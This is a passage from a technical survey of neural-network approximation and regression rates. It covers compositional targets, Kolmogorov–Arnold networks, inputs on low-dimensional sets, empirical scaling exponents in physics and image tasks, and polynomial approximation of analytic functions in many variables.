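Later work removed the need for special wiring. Kohler and Sophie Langer studied fully connected networks in 2021. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) improved a theorem by Farrell and colleagues that allows unbounded weights and many loss functions. For fully connected networks on general smooth functions, the earlier theorem gave a mean-square error rate of only n^(−r/(r+d)). The rate was slow because Yarotsky's construction places about ε^(−d/r) small subnetworks side by side, and connecting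 all the neurons in such a wide network roughly squares the number of weights.

Tang rearranges the subnetworks into a network whose width is only about the square root of that number. The total therefore stays near ε^(−d/r) even when the network is fully connected, and the rate becomes Stone's n^(−2r/(2r+d)), up to logarithms. With r = 2 and two inputs, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Tang applies the same construction to compositional functions and to inputs on low-dimensional surfaces.

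All these theorems concern a network whose training loss is the lowest possible or close to it. Schmidt-Hieber measures this gap by the expected optimisation error Δ, and the theorem holds if Δ is at most about the size of the statistical rate. If Δ is larger, the mean-square error lies between two constant multiples of Δ, so it depends on the training rather than on the structure of the function. Schmidt-Hieber does not establish how small gradient descent makes Δ.

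Finally, the constants can depend on d. For products f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d), Schmidt-Hieber treats the multiplication of all d factors as a single smooth piece and shows that the exponent of the rate does not depend on d. But if the factors can be as large as K, the bound on the size and derivatives of that piece is 2^d · K^d, which is about 10¹² for K = 2 and d = 20. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that such large constants may explain why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples.

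### Simulations with 100 to 560 samples

Bauer and Kohler tested their structured network on six functions of seven or ten variables with 100 or 200 noisy samples. They compared it with fully connected networks with one, three or six hidden layers, with radial basis functions (weighted sums of bumps around the sample points) and with nearest-neighbour averages. The table gives the median mean-square error over 50 repetitions with 200 samples and 5% noise, divided by the error of a constant fit. The column for fully connected networks shows the best of the three depths.

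| Target | Structured network | Fully connected | Radial basis functions | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested formula, 7 inputs | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Another nested formula, 7 inputs | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Nested formula, 10 inputs | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Sum of one-input functions | 0.0085 | 0.0050 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| exp(\|x\|) | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
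| First formula with mixed inputs | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.23 |

On the ten-input formula, the structured network's error was a seventh of the next best. On the last two targets, which Bauer and Kohler chose because all the inputs interact, radial basis functions did best. The structured network's results also varied a lot. On the first formula its median error was 0.038, but the middle half of the 50 results spanned 0.24.

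To estimate convergence rates, Bauer and Kohler fitted the first formula once at each of 24 sample sizes between 100 and 560. The structured network had the steepest slope, −1.28. The slopes for the fully connected networks ranged from −0.79 to −1.17, and the slope for nearest neighbours was −0.25. These results do not confirm the theorem, because its exponent, 2r/(2r + d*), is always below 1. Bauer and Kohler attribute the difference to the small samples, on which the error may not follow its long-run rate.

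### Uniform error and smooth activations

The regression rates above are for mean-square error, which in high dimension only weakly constrains the uniform error of a ReLU network. Suppose the difference between the fit and the target has a bounded slope and equals δ at some point. The difference is then at least δ/2 throughout a surrounding region whose width is proportional to δ and whose volume is proportional to δ^d. The mean-square error is therefore at least a constant times δ² · δ^d = δ^(d+2), so a mean-square error of 1/n guarantees only that the uniform error is at most about n^(−1/(d+2)).

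*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the uniform error of least-squares ReLU fits with bounded weights and slopes, whose width and depth grow fast enough with the sample size n. In the worst case over smooth targets, the expected uniform error is at least a constant times n^(−1/(d+1)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. This holds however many derivatives the targets have, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the noise is bounded. At this rate, halving the error takes 512 times as much data at d = 8 and about two million times as much at d = 20. The same fits can still have the optimal rate in mean-square error.

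Smooth activations can avoid the problem because a tall, narrow spike in a smooth function requires large derivatives. If the difference between fit and target has r bounded derivatives, a spike of height δ must be at least about δ^(1/r) wide, so the mean-square error is at least a constant times δ^(2+d/r). For large r, the uniform error is almost as small as the root-mean-square error.

Ding and colleagues use this idea for networks with smooth activations such as SiLU, which is t/(1 + e^(−t)). On compositional targets, the approximation term in their uniform bound depends on the smallest ratio of a piece's smoothness to its number of inputs, not on d. Smooth activations also performed better in their simulations.

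However, the theorem restricts the fit to networks whose derivatives of every order stay below fixed bounds, and it assumes rather than proves that the best approximation to the target is among them. Ding and colleagues prove such derivative bounds for a good approximating network only on most of the cube. The sampling term is also weak, because n samples count as only n/(L⁴W⁶) effective samples for a network of depth L and width W.

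### Are most functions compositional?

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly all functions of practical interest are compositional. They prove a conjecture by Poggio and Maia Fraser that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has a compositional form. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes its memory in small steps that each depend on only a few symbols. Writing out these steps gives a circuit of logic gates. In Poggio's version of the proof, each gate has at most three inputs, and the number of gates grows only as a power of the running time. Replacing each gate with a small network turns the circuit into a deep network of similar size.

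This network takes its inputs as strings of bits. A ReLU network needs steep ramps to convert real numbers into bits, as in Yarotsky's bit extraction. The number of gates also grows with the required precision. The rates of Bauer and Kohler and of Schmidt-Hieber assume a fixed number of pieces with bounded derivatives, so they do not follow from the existence of a circuit.

A function that a small circuit can compute may still be hard to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which shows that no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as modern cryptography assumes. Danhofer and colleagues therefore see compositional structure as necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

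*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a counterexample from physics, arguing that a few functions, each with only a few inputs, do not determine the path of a mass under the gravity of many others. A simulation can compute this path from small pieces, because the total force is a sum of terms that each involve two masses. But the simulation repeats these pieces over thousands of time steps, and if each step magnifies errors even slightly, the bound on the total error becomes enormous. The example is therefore better evidence that the number and steepness of the pieces matter than that the path has no compositional form.

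The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which builds every continuous function from one-variable functions and additions, shows most clearly why low-dimensional pieces must also be smooth to make a function easier to learn. If only the number of inputs per piece mattered, every continuous function would be as easy to learn as a function of one variable, which would contradict Stone's limit. The theorem's pieces must therefore be rough. If one-variable pieces with effective smoothness s and bounded constants could represent every function with r bounded derivatives, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem would give a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+1)). Stone's limit allows this rate only if s is at most r/d, which is 0.1 for r = 2 and d = 20.

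### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Ziming Liu and colleagues based a new kind of network on this theorem in *KAN* (2024). A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, replaces the weight on each connection with a trainable one-variable function, and its neurons only sum their inputs. The trainable functions are splines of degree k on G intervals.

If the target has a representation of this form with smooth enough pieces, the error falls as G^(−(k+1)), the grid rate for functions of one variable. For a fixed network shape, the number of parameters N is proportional to G + k, so with cubic splines the error falls as N^(−4) for any d. *KAN* describes this as beating the curse of dimensionality, but notes that the constant depends on the representation and hence on d. It also notes that the pieces in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem need not be smooth.

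The fast rate does not hold for smooth functions in general. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that a spline KAN of any depth needs at least a constant times (ε₀/ε)^(d/(4r)) parameters to approximate every function with r bounded derivatives to within ε, when ε is small. Neither the constant nor ε₀ depends on d. The proof rewrites the KAN as an ordinary network with the activation max(t, 0)^k, which at most squares the number of parameters, up to a constant factor. It then applies Yarotsky's argument, which uses bump functions and the VC dimension. The proof does not cover the extra SiLU term that practical KANs add to each spline.

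Poggio and colleagues had shown that ordinary networks also have dimension-free exponents on compositional functions. But *KAN* reports experiments on functions with known smooth representations in which the error of KANs fell at close to the predicted rate of N^(−4), while ordinary networks improved more slowly and then stalled. For four of these functions, including one with 100 inputs, Ni and colleagues built accurate KANs directly from the known formulas and converted them exactly into ordinary networks with the activation max(t, 0)³. The converted networks had more parameters but the same error, so an ordinary network can represent these functions accurately even where training does not find the weights.

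Ni and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on sums of simple functions, each applied to a weighted sum of some of the inputs. Their main example used squares and 16 inputs. KANs had a large advantage at moderate network sizes when each square involved a single input. The advantage shrank sharply when each square involved several inputs, and ordinary networks were generally better at the smallest sizes. At the largest size, KANs were ahead in every case shown. Squares suit KANs particularly well because a cubic spline can reproduce a square exactly, and the ranking changed with the function used.

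Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. Ni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which ordinary networks usually outperformed KANs matched for size and amount of computation, except at representing symbolic formulas. In another study, by Shukla and colleagues, spline KANs were less accurate and less efficient than ordinary networks on differential equations.

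## Data on low-dimensional sets, and the error exponents measured in practice

The rates so far hold for inputs anywhere in the cube, but real inputs often fill only a thin part of it. Suppose cameras track ten markers on a robot arm with three joints. The ten positions make 30 input variables, but the three joint angles determine all of them. The inputs therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside a 30-dimensional space, and a network only has to be accurate on that surface. The surface's intrinsic dimension k is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point on it, which is three here. Unlike compositional structure, low intrinsic dimension is a property of the inputs rather than the function.

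### Covering a curved surface with cells

A one-metre thread can wind through any number of dimensions, but cutting it every h metres always gives 1/h pieces, each of which fits into a cube of side h.

Surfaces behave in the same way. Suppose a function maps the k-dimensional unit cube onto the surface and stretches distances by at most a factor S. If we divide the cube into (1/h)^k small cubes of side h, each has diameter √k · h and maps to a patch of surface with diameter at most S√k · h. About (1/h)^k cells of this size therefore cover the surface, however many coordinates its points have. For the robot arm, h = 0.1 gives about 1,000 cells, up to a constant factor, while a grid on the full 30-dimensional cube has 10³⁰.

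Counting cells also defines a dimension for sets that are not smooth. Let M(h) be the smallest number of cubes of side h that cover a set. The Minkowski dimension is the limit of log M(h)/log(1/h) as h shrinks to zero (or the upper limit, if the ratio keeps fluctuating). For a smooth k-dimensional surface, it equals k. The Koch curve, a fractal, is built by repeatedly replacing every line segment with four segments a third as long. Dividing h by three therefore multiplies the number of cubes by four, and the dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26.

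In *Adaptive Approximation and Estimation of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) applied three dimension estimators to 30,000 images from each of two standard collections. The estimates were 13, 29 and 37 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and 9, 26 and 28 for small photographs with 1,024 pixels. All are far below the number of pixels, but the estimates for each collection differ by up to a factor of about three, and the intrinsic dimension k appears in the exponent of the rates.

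### Network rates on such sets

Nakada and Imaizumi proved that ReLU networks can approximate a function with fewer weights when its inputs have low intrinsic dimension. If f has r bounded derivatives and the inputs lie on a set of Minkowski dimension below k, some network with N non-zero weights approximates f on that set with a uniform error of at most a constant times N^(−r/k). The number of layers does not grow as the error shrinks.

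The proof modifies Yarotsky's construction by placing Taylor polynomials only on the cells that the set touches. Each polynomial fades to zero just outside its cell. At any point in the set, the polynomial for the cell containing it is close to f. Shifting f to make it positive ensures that the faded neighbouring polynomials are not much larger, so the maximum of all the polynomials is also close to f. To keep the number of layers fixed, the proof sorts the cells into groups whose members lie far apart. The network adds the polynomials within each group, then takes the maximum over the groups.

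The exponent no longer depends on the input dimension d, but the constants still do. The bound on the network's size includes 84 · 5^d weights for taking the maximum. This number does not depend on the accuracy, but for 20 inputs it is about 8 × 10¹⁵.

Suppose the inputs lie on a set of dimension k and the target function has smoothness r. For regression from n noisy samples, the network with the lowest training loss then has a mean-square error of at most a constant times n^(−2r/(2r+k)), up to logarithms. No method can achieve a better exponent for all sets of dimension k. With r = 2 and 20 input variables confined to a three-dimensional surface, reducing the mean-square error to a tenth takes about 56 times as much data, compared with a million times as much if the inputs fill all 20 dimensions.

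Nakada and Imaizumi cite proofs that nearest-neighbour averages, kernel regression and Gaussian processes also have rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension k, if the inputs lie on a smooth surface or have a regular enough distribution. The network theorem also covers irregular sets such as fractals. Even so, low intrinsic dimension is a weaker argument for networks in particular than compositional structure, which wavelet series provably cannot use.

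### Low-dimensional data and compositional targets together

Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combined the two assumptions. They first proved that fully connected networks of width W and depth about L can approximate a single smooth function on a set of dimension k with an error of order (WL)^(−2r/k). This is the superconvergent rate from bit extraction, with k in place of d.

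Bit extraction needs a way to look up the stored value for each cell. On a full grid, the network can calculate a cell's place in the list from its coordinates. A curved surface touches only about (1/h)^k cells, and there is no simple formula for numbering them. Nagler and Langer project the cells' positions onto a line so that they stay apart, and store the digits of each position next to the value for that cell. The network compares the input's position with the stored ones and returns the value that matches. Storing the positions takes extra bits, which adds a logarithmic factor to the length of the description. Nagler and Langer prove that this factor is unavoidable if one family of networks has to work for every set of dimension k.

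In the compositional theorem, each piece v has a smoothness r_v and an intrinsic dimension k_v, measured on the inputs that reach it. The piece with the largest ratio k_v/r_v determines the rate. If that piece has dimension k* and smoothness r*, the mean-square error of the best fit to n noisy samples is of order n^(−2r*/(2r*+k*)), up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose the inputs lie on a three-dimensional surface, the inner pieces compute 50 features from them, and a final function combines all 50. A map with bounded slope cannot raise the dimension of a set, so the 50 features also lie on a set of dimension at most three. The final function then counts as having three inputs, whereas under the earlier compositional theorems it would count as having 50.

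Nagler and Langer track the effect of nesting: with ℓ levels and slopes of at most C, each piece has to be more accurate than the whole by a factor of about ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ. They do not track most of the constants, which in such results typically grow exponentially with the dimension and the smoothness.

### Noise around the surface

Measurement noise pushes the inputs off the surface in every direction. If the noise has size δ, the inputs fill a thin layer whose Minkowski dimension is d, because cells much smaller than δ have to fill its thickness. But Nagler and Langer point out that about (1/h)^k cells of width h still cover the layer when h ≥ 3δ. Their theorem only uses the number of cells at the width that matches the target accuracy, so it still holds for errors down to about δ^r.

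Below that error, the number of cells grows like h^(−d), and the guaranteed exponent in N drops from r/k to r/d. For example, with r = 2, k = 3, d = 20, noise of size 0.01 and constants of 1, each further correct digit takes 32 times as many parameters until the error reaches 10⁻⁴, and ten billion times as many after that. On a log-log plot, this change in slope would look like a plateau.

If the noise has no sharp limit, the change is gradual. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ignores regions where inputs rarely fall and counts the cells needed to cover the rest. In one example, the inputs have a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation in the i-th direction is at most a constant times e^(−θi). The effective dimension is then about √(ln n/θ) for sample size n. It grows with n because a larger sample allows a more accurate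 fit, and narrower directions then start to matter. With θ = 1, the dimension is 2.6 at n = 1,000 and 3.7 at n = 1,000,000. The corresponding exponent in mean-square error at r = 2 falls from 0.60 to 0.52, so a log-log plot of error against sample size is slightly curved.

### A prediction for the slope

The cell count leads to a prediction that one can test. On the full cube, the mean-square error of a piecewise linear fit falls like N^(−4/d). On a k-dimensional surface, k takes the place of d, so

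mean-square error ≈ C · N^(−4/k).

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) conjecture that well-trained ReLU networks follow this rule. They expect an exponent of at least 4/k, since the error can fall faster if the function has a simple structure. They measure a network's size by its number of parameters N, not its number of linear pieces, because a deep ReLU network can have far more pieces than parameters but cannot adjust them independently. If the error is raised to the power p instead of squared, 4/k becomes 2p/k.

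The same argument applies to the number of samples. If n noise-free points cover the surface and the network is close to linear between neighbouring points, the mean-square error falls as n^(−4/k). Neither version of the argument is a theorem about trained networks.

### Random teachers and their students

Testing the conjecture requires separate measurements of k and of the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan measured k from the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, μ is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The volume of a k-dimensional ball is proportional to the kth power of its radius. If the points are locally spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second-nearest, so μ exceeds t with probability t^(−k) for any t ≥ 1. For example, μ is above 2 for a quarter of all points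 in two dimensions, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives k.

They applied the method to the outputs of each trained network's last hidden layer, not to the raw inputs, so their "data manifold" depends on the task as well as the data. On artificial data, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated higher dimensions.

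The main test used "teacher" networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 600 neurons. Each teacher's output depended on between 2 and 19 input variables. Smaller "student" networks learned to imitate the teacher from a constant supply of fresh random inputs, so neither noise nor a shortage of samples limited them. Sharma and Kaplan fitted a straight line to the log-log plot of error against N. To decide where the line should end, they fitted circles to progressively more points, starting with the first few, and kept the set whose circle had the largest radius, since that set was the straightest.

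The measured exponent a was close to 4/k for both mean-square error and cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities that behaves like squared error when errors are small. In a separate test with k of about 7, changing the power p changed the exponent as predicted.

The number of input variables was a less accurate guide than the measured k, since it was about 5.5/a instead of 4/a. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers depend too simply on some of their inputs. When they picked the most non-linear of 5,000 teachers, the factor fell from 5.48 to 4.61.

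Sharma and Kaplan did not fully understand why the straight lines eventually ended, but they thought optimisation was failing, perhaps because of limited numerical precision. The networks trained on fresh, noise-free data, which rules out overfitting to a fixed sample and so supports this explanation. Deeper student networks also followed the line to larger sizes and smaller errors. In tests on image collections, by contrast, the power law ended because of overfitting.

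Outside the artificial tasks, the agreement was mixed. The exponent matched 4/k well for networks that classify small photographs, but the trends on three other image collections were less clear. For language models, the known exponent a = 0.076 gives 4/a of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90, which satisfies the inequality but is far from equality. The same method gave a dimension of about 7 for the words within one passage, so it does not assign text a single dimension.

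### Physics formulas with inputs that fill the cube

Michaud and colleagues found a similar pattern that low-dimensional inputs cannot explain. They drew the inputs to their physics formulas uniformly from a box, so the data had the full dimension d.

After 20,000 steps of Adam, the ReLU networks were less accurate than a simplex interpolant of the same size on functions of one or two inputs, but often more accurate on functions of three or more. For small networks, the root-mean-square error usually fell with size N like N^(−2/d*), where d* is the largest number of variables that any single step of the target formula combines. Most formulas consist of additions, multiplications and functions of one variable, so d* is usually 2 and the error falls like 1/N for any number of inputs. For large networks, the error fell more slowly than this, and sometimes more slowly than the interpolant's.

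Michaud and colleagues attribute the fast rate to the modular structure of the formulas, which is the compositional structure of the previous theorems. To test this, they built networks with a separate subnetwork for each step of the formula, connected in the same order. These modular networks improved at about the same rate as fully connected ones and were slightly more accurate. With six layers of weights and a width of 100, they were more accurate even though the fully connected networks had about 2.5 times as many parameters.

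This is good evidence that modular structure is enough to produce the observed rate, but weaker evidence that the fully connected networks learned that structure, because nobody looked for the modules in their weights. The disagreement with Sharma and Kaplan is smaller than it seems, since a network that computes a formula step by step may compress its inputs as it does so. Michaud and colleagues call the two explanations related.

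Their tanh networks showed no clean power law, and one example explains part of the reason. Four neurons with a smooth activation σ can multiply two numbers, because for small λ

σ(b + λ(x + y)) + σ(b − λ(x + y)) − σ(b + λ(x − y)) − σ(b − λ(x − y)) ≈ 4λ²σ″(b) · xy.

Dividing by 4λ²σ″(b) gives the product, and the error vanishes as λ approaches zero. Twelve neurons can therefore compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ to any accuracy. The approximation error is essentially zero at widths of 12 or more, but the measured error of the trained networks kept falling smoothly as they grew. It always stayed more than ten orders of magnitude above the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The accurate solutions need tiny inner weights and huge output weights in an exact ratio.

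To see why training stops early, Michaud and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around a trained tanh network. The loss was steep in a few directions and nearly flat in most others, and the gradient pointed mainly along the steep ones. Adam therefore tends to oscillate along the steep directions instead of moving along the flat ones.

They tried three remedies on networks with 40 neurons per hidden layer:

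- BFGS, which uses estimates of the curvature, reached a root-mean-square error of 10⁻⁷ on polynomials of one variable before rounding errors stopped it.
- Moving only along directions of low curvature then reduced the error by a further factor of more than two.
- Splitting the network into two halves and training the second half on the error of the first lowered the error by another five to six orders of magnitude on similar problems. The best results were near 10⁻¹⁴.

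The gains shrank quickly with dimension. On the sum of three products, which has six inputs, BFGS with two-stage training reduced the error only from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. BFGS also stores an N × N matrix, which limits it to small networks.

### Particle collisions with a known number of variables

In some regression problems from particle physics, theory fixes k exactly. The amplitude of a collision determines how likely each outcome is, and calculating it can be slow. A surrogate is a network that learns the squared amplitude from examples. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026) measured how the surrogate's error falls for 11 kinds of collision.

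When two particles collide and m come out, each of the m + 2 particles has three components of momentum. Conservation of energy and momentum removes four of these numbers. Rotating the whole collision or viewing it from a moving frame does not change the squared amplitude, which removes another six. That leaves k = 3(m + 2) − 10 = 3m − 4 variables.

The main network was fully connected and received one number for each pair of particles. With five outgoing particles, there are 21 pairs but only 11 independent variables, so the inputs lie on an 11-dimensional surface. The data had almost no noise. Bahl and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 100 to a million, the number of samples from 10 to about a million, and the computation from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They tuned the learning rate on small networks and used a parametrisation that keeps the best learning rate the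 same for larger ones.

The table gives the exponents in n of the mean-square error for networks with a million parameters.

| Outgoing particles | k | Predicted minimum 4/k | Kinds of collision | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.72 and 2.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.23 to 1.93 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.77 |

The exponent falls as k rises, and it is always above the minimum when there are three or more outgoing particles. The details of the particles mattered much less than their number. The value of 1.93, which stands out among the collisions with k = 5, is for the production of two top quarks and a Higgs boson, the only case in which the network learned the amplitude instead of its logarithm.

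Bahl and colleagues regard both collisions with two outgoing particles as outliers. The amplitudes of these collisions rise sharply when the particles leave almost along the beam. A linear fit on each cell is poor near such a peak, and in low dimension a larger share of the samples lies near the peaks. The collision with the exponent of 1.72 has the stronger peaks, which fits this explanation, but there are only two cases.

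The number of samples mattered most, and increasing network size beyond 10,000 parameters brought little benefit. For the collision with five outgoing particles, more computation stopped reducing the mean-square error at 0.24 with 100 samples, 0.0051 with 10,000 and 0.00038 with 313,000. The fitted law for samples, (10.1/n)^0.765, also gives 0.0051 at n = 10,000, so the number of samples explains that plateau.

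Short training caused a different plateau. In 2024, Bresó and colleagues found that neural-network surrogates for the top-quark and Higgs collision stopped improving as the sample grew, while classical interpolation kept improving. Those networks had made only 100 passes through the data. When Bahl and colleagues trained on the same data for longer, the error kept falling.

Measured exponents were also useful for forecasting. For a collision with k = 8, two short runs with 100 and about 320 samples had errors of 0.123 and 0.042, which gives an exponent of 0.94. Extrapolating with this exponent correctly predicted that the error would reach 0.001 at 17,000 samples. The two runs together took less than four minutes on a graphics processor. Extrapolating from the larger run with the theoretical minimum exponent of 0.5 would have predicted 560,000 samples.

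The estimated dimension of the last hidden layers was close to the expected value, and sometimes slightly above it, once the network had 10,000 parameters and 10,000 samples. This supports the neighbour-distance method more strongly than the teacher–student tests do, because here the laws of physics determine the correct dimension.

### Magnet images

In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) studied a problem with many more inputs. They simulated two stacked magnetic layers, one twisted slightly against the other, for 162,782 random combinations of three physical parameters: the twist angle, the strength of the coupling between neighbouring atoms in a layer, and the anisotropy, which measures how strongly the magnetism tends to point out of the layer. Each simulation produced two images of 100 by 100 pixels, and a network had to recover one of the three parameters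 from the 20,000 pixel values.

Training sets ranged from 224 to 114,688 samples. The fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 4 to 512 neurons and between about 80,000 and ten million parameters. Čadež and Kim also tested two standard image networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained about 20 copies of most networks, with different random starting weights, and took the geometric mean of the mean-square errors because a few bad runs of small networks distort the ordinary mean.

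| Recovered parameter | Exponent in n, across network sizes | Exponent in N, across sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Twist angle | 1.4 to 2.3 | No power law |
| Coupling | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.22 to 0.99 |
| Anisotropy | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.18 to 0.43 |

The exponent in n tended to rise with network size, and the exponent in N for the coupling rose steadily with the number of samples. Networks with one or two hidden layers had lower exponents in n than deeper ones, but going beyond three layers raised the exponent little.

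Čadež and Kim describe the exponents as largely unexplained and do not compare them with any predicted dimension. Since only three parameters varied, the images would lie on a three-dimensional surface if they changed smoothly with the parameters. The piecewise linear rule would then predict an exponent of at least 4/3. Most of the measured exponents in n are at or above this value, and the lowest ones for the coupling come from small networks. But magnetic patterns can change abruptly, so the assumption of smoothness is uncertain.

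The power laws in n broke down above 28,672 samples. The error fell more slowly for the coupling and the anisotropy, and for the twist angle it fluctuated near 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, which Čadež and Kim attribute to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. This is doubtful, because 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ is a squared error. The root-mean-square error is 0.0004, thousands of times the rounding error of a single 32-bit number near 1, so rounding errors would have to build up a great deal inside the network to explain it. Training could also be the cause, since every run had at most 200 passes through the data and the results for large networks depended strongly on how the learning rate decreased.

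### Different causes of the same exponent

For noise-free data and a method that fits polynomials on cells, the exponent of the mean-square error is 2r/k, where r is the smoothness and k is the dimension. A measured slope therefore determines only the ratio r/k. The collisions with k = 8 and k = 11 have exponents of about 1 and 0.77, close to the 1 and 0.73 given by 8/k. A fit that uses four derivatives would have this rate, and so would a piecewise linear fit to a sum of functions that each depend on half of the variables.

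Measuring the dimension separately does not decide between these explanations. Sharma and Kaplan summed two random teachers with three inputs each, giving a target with six inputs. The students' last layer had a dimension of about six, but the exponent was about 4/3, the value for three dimensions. When they summed a teacher with three inputs and one with six, the exponent again followed the larger teacher's input dimension, not the total. A network can apparently learn the parts side by side, so its error can fall faster than the dimension of its data suggests.

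The exponent can also change while the data and k stay the same. For the top-quark and Higgs collision, the exponent in N was 0.60 with 100 samples, 1.00 with 10,000 and 1.85 with 100,000, because the curves flatten early when there are few samples. A transformer that builds in the symmetry between identical particles had an exponent in n of 1.30 on this collision, compared with 1.93 for the fully connected network. Bahl and colleagues had trouble tuning the transformer here, so its lower exponent may reflect the training more than the architecture. On the collision with five outgoing particles, the transformer had the higher exponent, 0.91 compared with 0.77. For the magnets, the exponents differed among the three parameters even though the images were the same.

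Experiments that change only the inputs come closer to isolating the effect of dimension. Nakada and Imaizumi took one function of 128 variables and drew the inputs from spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 or 100, with the same network design, noise and sample sizes of 100 to 1,000. As the sample size grew, the error fell faster for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. The number of variables per term cannot explain the difference, because the function is always the same sum of terms with at most two variables each. But the function may also vary less on a lower-dimensional sphere, which could make it easier to learn for reasons other than the dimension itself.

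## Analytic functions and high-dimensional differential equations

A function of many variables can still be easy to approximate if most of them hardly matter. Models of uncertain materials often have this property. To predict the flow of water through rock, for example, engineers can write the rock's permeability as an average plus a sum of fixed patterns ψ₁, ψ₂, …, each multiplied by an unknown number yⱼ between −1 and 1. The water pressure at a given point is then a function of y₁, y₂, …, and computing each value takes a full simulation. There may be infinitely many patterns, but if the later ones have small amplitude, their multipliers barely affect the pressure. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) surveys what polynomials and networks can achieve on such functions.

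### The best s polynomials

The building blocks are Legendre polynomials, which start with 1, y and (3y² − 1)/2. Multiplying one per variable gives a polynomial in many variables. These products are orthogonal, and we can scale them to have a mean square of 1. If we then write f as a weighted sum of them and keep only some terms, the mean-square error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms left out. The best s-term approximation therefore keeps the s terms whose coefficients are largest in absolute value, so the choice of terms depends on f rather than being fixed in advance.

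An analytic function extends beyond the interval from −1 to 1 into the complex plane. For each variable, the extension covers an ellipse around the interval, whose size is given by a number ρⱼ > 1. Apart from slowly growing factors, the coefficient of the term with degrees ν₁, …, ν_d is at most a constant times

ρ₁^(−ν₁) · … · ρ_d^(−ν_d).

This is above e^(−R) only if ν₁ log ρ₁ + … + ν_d log ρ_d is below R. The lists of degrees that satisfy this condition fill a d-dimensional pyramid, and for large R there are about R^d/(d! · log ρ₁ · … · log ρ_d) of them. Setting s equal to this number and solving for R gives an error of about

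exp(−c · s^(1/d)), where c = (d! · log ρ₁ · … · log ρ_d)^(1/d).

Adcock and Dexter prove a bound of this form for the uniform error, with a smaller c.

A variable with a large ρⱼ increases c, so unequal dependence on the variables already helps. But d remains in the exponent, so doubling the number of correct digits multiplies s by 2^d, which is 256 for eight variables and about a million for 20. As Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues point out, s^(1/8) is only about 3.2 at s = 10,000.

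### A rate that does not contain d

For infinitely many variables, the theory needs a condition on how quickly their importance decreases. The ellipse with parameter ρ extends beyond the interval by (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 − 1 at each end. Each variable yⱼ has a weight bⱼ ≥ 0, which multiplies the extension of its ellipse. The function must be analytic, and at most 1 in absolute value, on every combination of ellipses for which these weighted extensions sum to at most 1. If bⱼ is small, the ellipse for yⱼ can be large, so the function is very smooth in that variable. In the permeability model, bⱼ is proportional to the largest value of |ψⱼ|.

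The summability condition is that b₁^p + b₂^p + … is finite for some p below 1. The best s-term approximation then has a root-mean-square error of at most

C · s^(−(1/p − 1/2)),

where C depends on p and the prices but not on the number of variables. If bⱼ = 1/j², for example, every p above 1/2 satisfies the condition, so the exponent can be as close to 3/2 as desired.

The main step of the proof shows that the polynomial coefficients satisfy the same condition as the prices, so the pth powers of their absolute values have a finite sum A^p. When the coefficients are sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value, the first k are at least as large as the kth, so the kth is at most A/k^(1/p). The squares of the coefficients after the first s then add up to at most a constant times s^(1−2/p), and taking the square root gives the rate.

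Adcock and colleagues compare the two rates on a product of factors proportional to 1/(yᵢ + 1 + i^1.5). As its variable runs from −1 to 1, the first factor changes threefold, the tenth by 6% and the hundredth by 0.2%. The condition holds for every p above 2/3, so the predicted error is close to 1/s. With four variables, the measured error followed the exponential bound. With 16 or 32, it was closer to the 1/s prediction, even though the exponential bound eventually falls faster for any finite d.

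With finitely many variables, the sum of the bⱼ^p is finite for every p, so the theorem allows any exponent. But the constant C can be very large if many variables matter equally.

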